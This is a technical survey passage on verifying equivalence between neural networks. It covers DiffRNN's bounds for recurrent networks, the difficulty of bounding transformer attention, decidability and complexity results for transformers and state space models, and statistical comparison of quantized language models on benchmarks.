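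However, a small value of a also makes a simple network lose information about earlier inputs. If each step halves the effect of an earlier input, about 0.1% of that effect remains after ten steps. A nonlinear network can retain information for longer by settling near one of two values, much like a register. The checker would then have to prove that both networks always settle near the same value.

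### DiffRNN

*DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) avoids induction by fixing the length of the sequence. A recurrent network that runs for T steps is the same as a feed-forward network with T layers that share their weights and each receive a new input. DiffRNN can therefore bound the difference between two networks layer by layer.

The new difficulty is the activation function. For the sigmoid and tanh, the tool has to bound σ(x + d) − σ(x), where x is the reference neuron's weighted sum and d is the difference between the two neurons' sums. This expression always increases with d, and for a fixed positive d it is largest at x = −d/2, where x and x + d lie on either side of the steepest part of the curve. Properties like these let the tool compute the exact range from a few formulas, without a search.

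Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, also multiply sigmoid and tanh values. DiffRNN estimates the range of these products with a numerical optimizer and checks it with an SMT solver, widening the range slightly until the proof succeeds.

The researchers compared networks with copies whose weights they had rounded from 32 to 16 bits. Each row of the table covers 200 queries. In half of them, every input could vary by 1% of its range around a test example, and in the other half, three chosen inputs could take any value. POPQORN is a verifier for single recurrent networks, and the researchers applied it to each network joined with its copy.

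| Network and task | Steps | Neurons | ε | DiffRNN proved | POPQORN proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, digits | 4 | 128 | 1 | 200 | 54 |
| Simple, digits | 7 | 32 | 1 | 157 | 15 |
| Simple, digits | 14 | 8 | 1 | 145 | 72 |
| Simple, human activity | 3 | 128 | 2 | 200 | 172 |
| Simple, human activity | 11 | 8 | 2 | 198 | 147 |
| LSTM, human activity | 11 | 8 | 0.1 | 200 | 0 |

When classifying digits, DiffRNN proved fewer queries as the number of steps rose, even though the networks became much smaller. It proved none for LSTMs that classify digits, because the ranges became loose after two steps. Mohammadinejad and colleagues put the tool's limit at one layer and about 20 steps. Rounding to 16 bits is a very mild change, so these results don't show how well the method would work on pruned or retrained networks.

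### Transformers and their growing context

A transformer's state grows with the length of the text. In each layer, it stores vectors for every token (a word or part of a word) it has processed, so a text of 2,000 tokens takes twice as much storage as one of 1,000. Attention scores each stored position, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and computes a weighted average of the stored vectors.

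A relation between two transformers must therefore cover a growing list of stored vectors, for example by requiring each vector to differ from its counterpart by at most r. This may be less difficult than it sounds, because in most language models each position uses only itself and earlier positions, and its stored vectors never change afterwards. On a given text, differences pass from one layer to the next, without the step-to-step loop of a recurrent network.

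Attention also doesn't have to amplify differences as the text grows. If no attention score changes by more than 0.01, no attention weight changes by more than about 2%, regardless of the number of tokens. A bound that holds for every text length is therefore conceivable, though it would still grow from layer to layer.

Computing tight bounds is hard because each score is a sum of products of two values that both depend on the input. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear bounds allow xy to be anything from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that using two bounding planes at once would give tighter bounds, but the number of planes would grow exponentially through the network. It derives better single planes instead and uses them to verify one transformer at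 a time.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) describes transformers as still largely beyond what verification tools can handle, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few known works on verifying them. Tools such as Emerge and TrainVerify compare very large transformers, but only when both versions have the same weights. There may be no published tool that proves ε-equivalence for two transformers with different weights.

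*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead approximates a transformer by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a weight on each transition, and tests statistically whether two models define the same distribution over texts. The method needs a matrix with about V²ᴸ entries for a vocabulary of V tokens and texts of up to L tokens. That is about a million entries when V = 2 and L = 10, but about 10²⁸ when V = 50,000 and L = 3.

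### What a program can decide

For some kinds of network, no program can decide equivalence in every case. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* for recurrent networks with one ReLU layer, exact fractions as weights, a softmax output and no limit on the length of the text. Their proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. While the program is running, the network gives probability ½ to the letter "a" and ½ to the end of the text. When the program halts, the probability of ending rises to about 0.73 for one step. A second network always gives ½ to each. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the simulated program never halts, which no program can decide in general.

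The simulation needs unlimited memory, which it stores in the digits of individual numbers, but real networks have a fixed number of bits per number. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each has at most 2ᵏᴰ states. A network with 128 neurons of 16 bits each is effectively a circuit with 2,048 one-bit registers. Equivalence is therefore decidable for such networks, and methods for sequential circuits apply in principle.

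Most results on other architectures concern a simpler question, whether any input makes the model accept. An equivalence checker could answer it by comparing the model with one that never accepts, so checking equivalence is at least as hard. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) and *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) study this question for transformers. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies it for state space models, whose state changes by a linear formula at each step.

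In the table, "hard attention" means only the highest-scoring positions count, and "log precision" means the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text length. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains problems a program can solve with exponential memory.

| Model | Precision | Text length | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
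| Transformer, hard attention | exact or log | unlimited | acceptance undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer, hard attention | exact | at most n | acceptance NP-complete if the input spells out n in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if n is in binary | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer, softmax or hard attention, repeating position codes | fixed | unlimited | acceptance in NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
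| Transformer, softmax, two attention layers, no position codes or masking | exact | unlimited | acceptance undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Transformer, each position attends to exactly one other | exact or fixed | unlimited | equivalence EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| State space model, diagonal update | exact or log | unlimited | acceptance undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
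| State space model, diagonal update | fixed | unlimited | acceptance PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |

The softmax result holds because a transformer can test polynomial equations whose variables are the number of times each token occurs. No program can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution. The EXPSPACE result relies on fairly small transformers that can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is 65,536 for N = 4 and over four billion for N = 5. Two such models might differ only on texts of about that length.

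Deployed models have fixed precision and usually a maximum text length, so their equivalence is decidable. If the length limit is modest, a text on which two models differ is a short certificate that they aren't equivalent, as a differing input is for feed-forward networks. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one. The worst cases may be unusual, however. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't contain huge counters and might therefore be easier to verify.

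### Generated text

When a language model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of its next input, so generation brings back the feedback loop of a recurrent network. Once two models choose different tokens, comparing their later scores position by position no longer makes sense.

Even very similar models will usually diverge as they generate text. If two models choose different tokens 1% of the time when given the same text, and these disagreements are independent, they have about a 37% chance of generating the same 100 tokens. For 500 tokens, the chance is below 1%.

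An easier check gives both models the same fixed text and compares only their scores for the next token. This is an ordinary comparison on one input, so ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence apply. The check can also support a claim about generated text, using the relation "both models have the same text so far". If the models are Top-1 equivalent on every text up to the length limit, and each always chooses its top token, both add the same token at every step. Each step therefore preserves the relation, and the outputs are identical.

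Many services sample each token from the model's next-token distribution. Suppose that on every text, the two models' distributions are close enough that paired random choices differ with probability at most 0.001. Then the chance of any difference within 500 tokens is at most 0.5, a weak guarantee for such a demanding condition. δ-Top-1 equivalence is easier to satisfy, but it ignores low-confidence choices, and a difference in just one of them can make the two models' texts diverge.

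Two models can write different texts and still reach the same answer, which may be all that a user needs. If the models may write any number of intermediate steps, no program can decide in general whether they always reach the same answer. This is because a transformer with unlimited intermediate steps can simulate any computer program, as *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports.

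In practice, people compare answers on a benchmark. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines two 4-bit versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 percentage points apart, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong between the versions and 8.5% changed from wrong to right. The paper recommends treating equivalence as a statistical claim with a stated margin and a large enough sample. If the true scores are equal and this many answers change, a test with a 5% error rate would need roughly 3,800 problems to have an 80% chance of showing that the scores differ by less than 2 percentage points.
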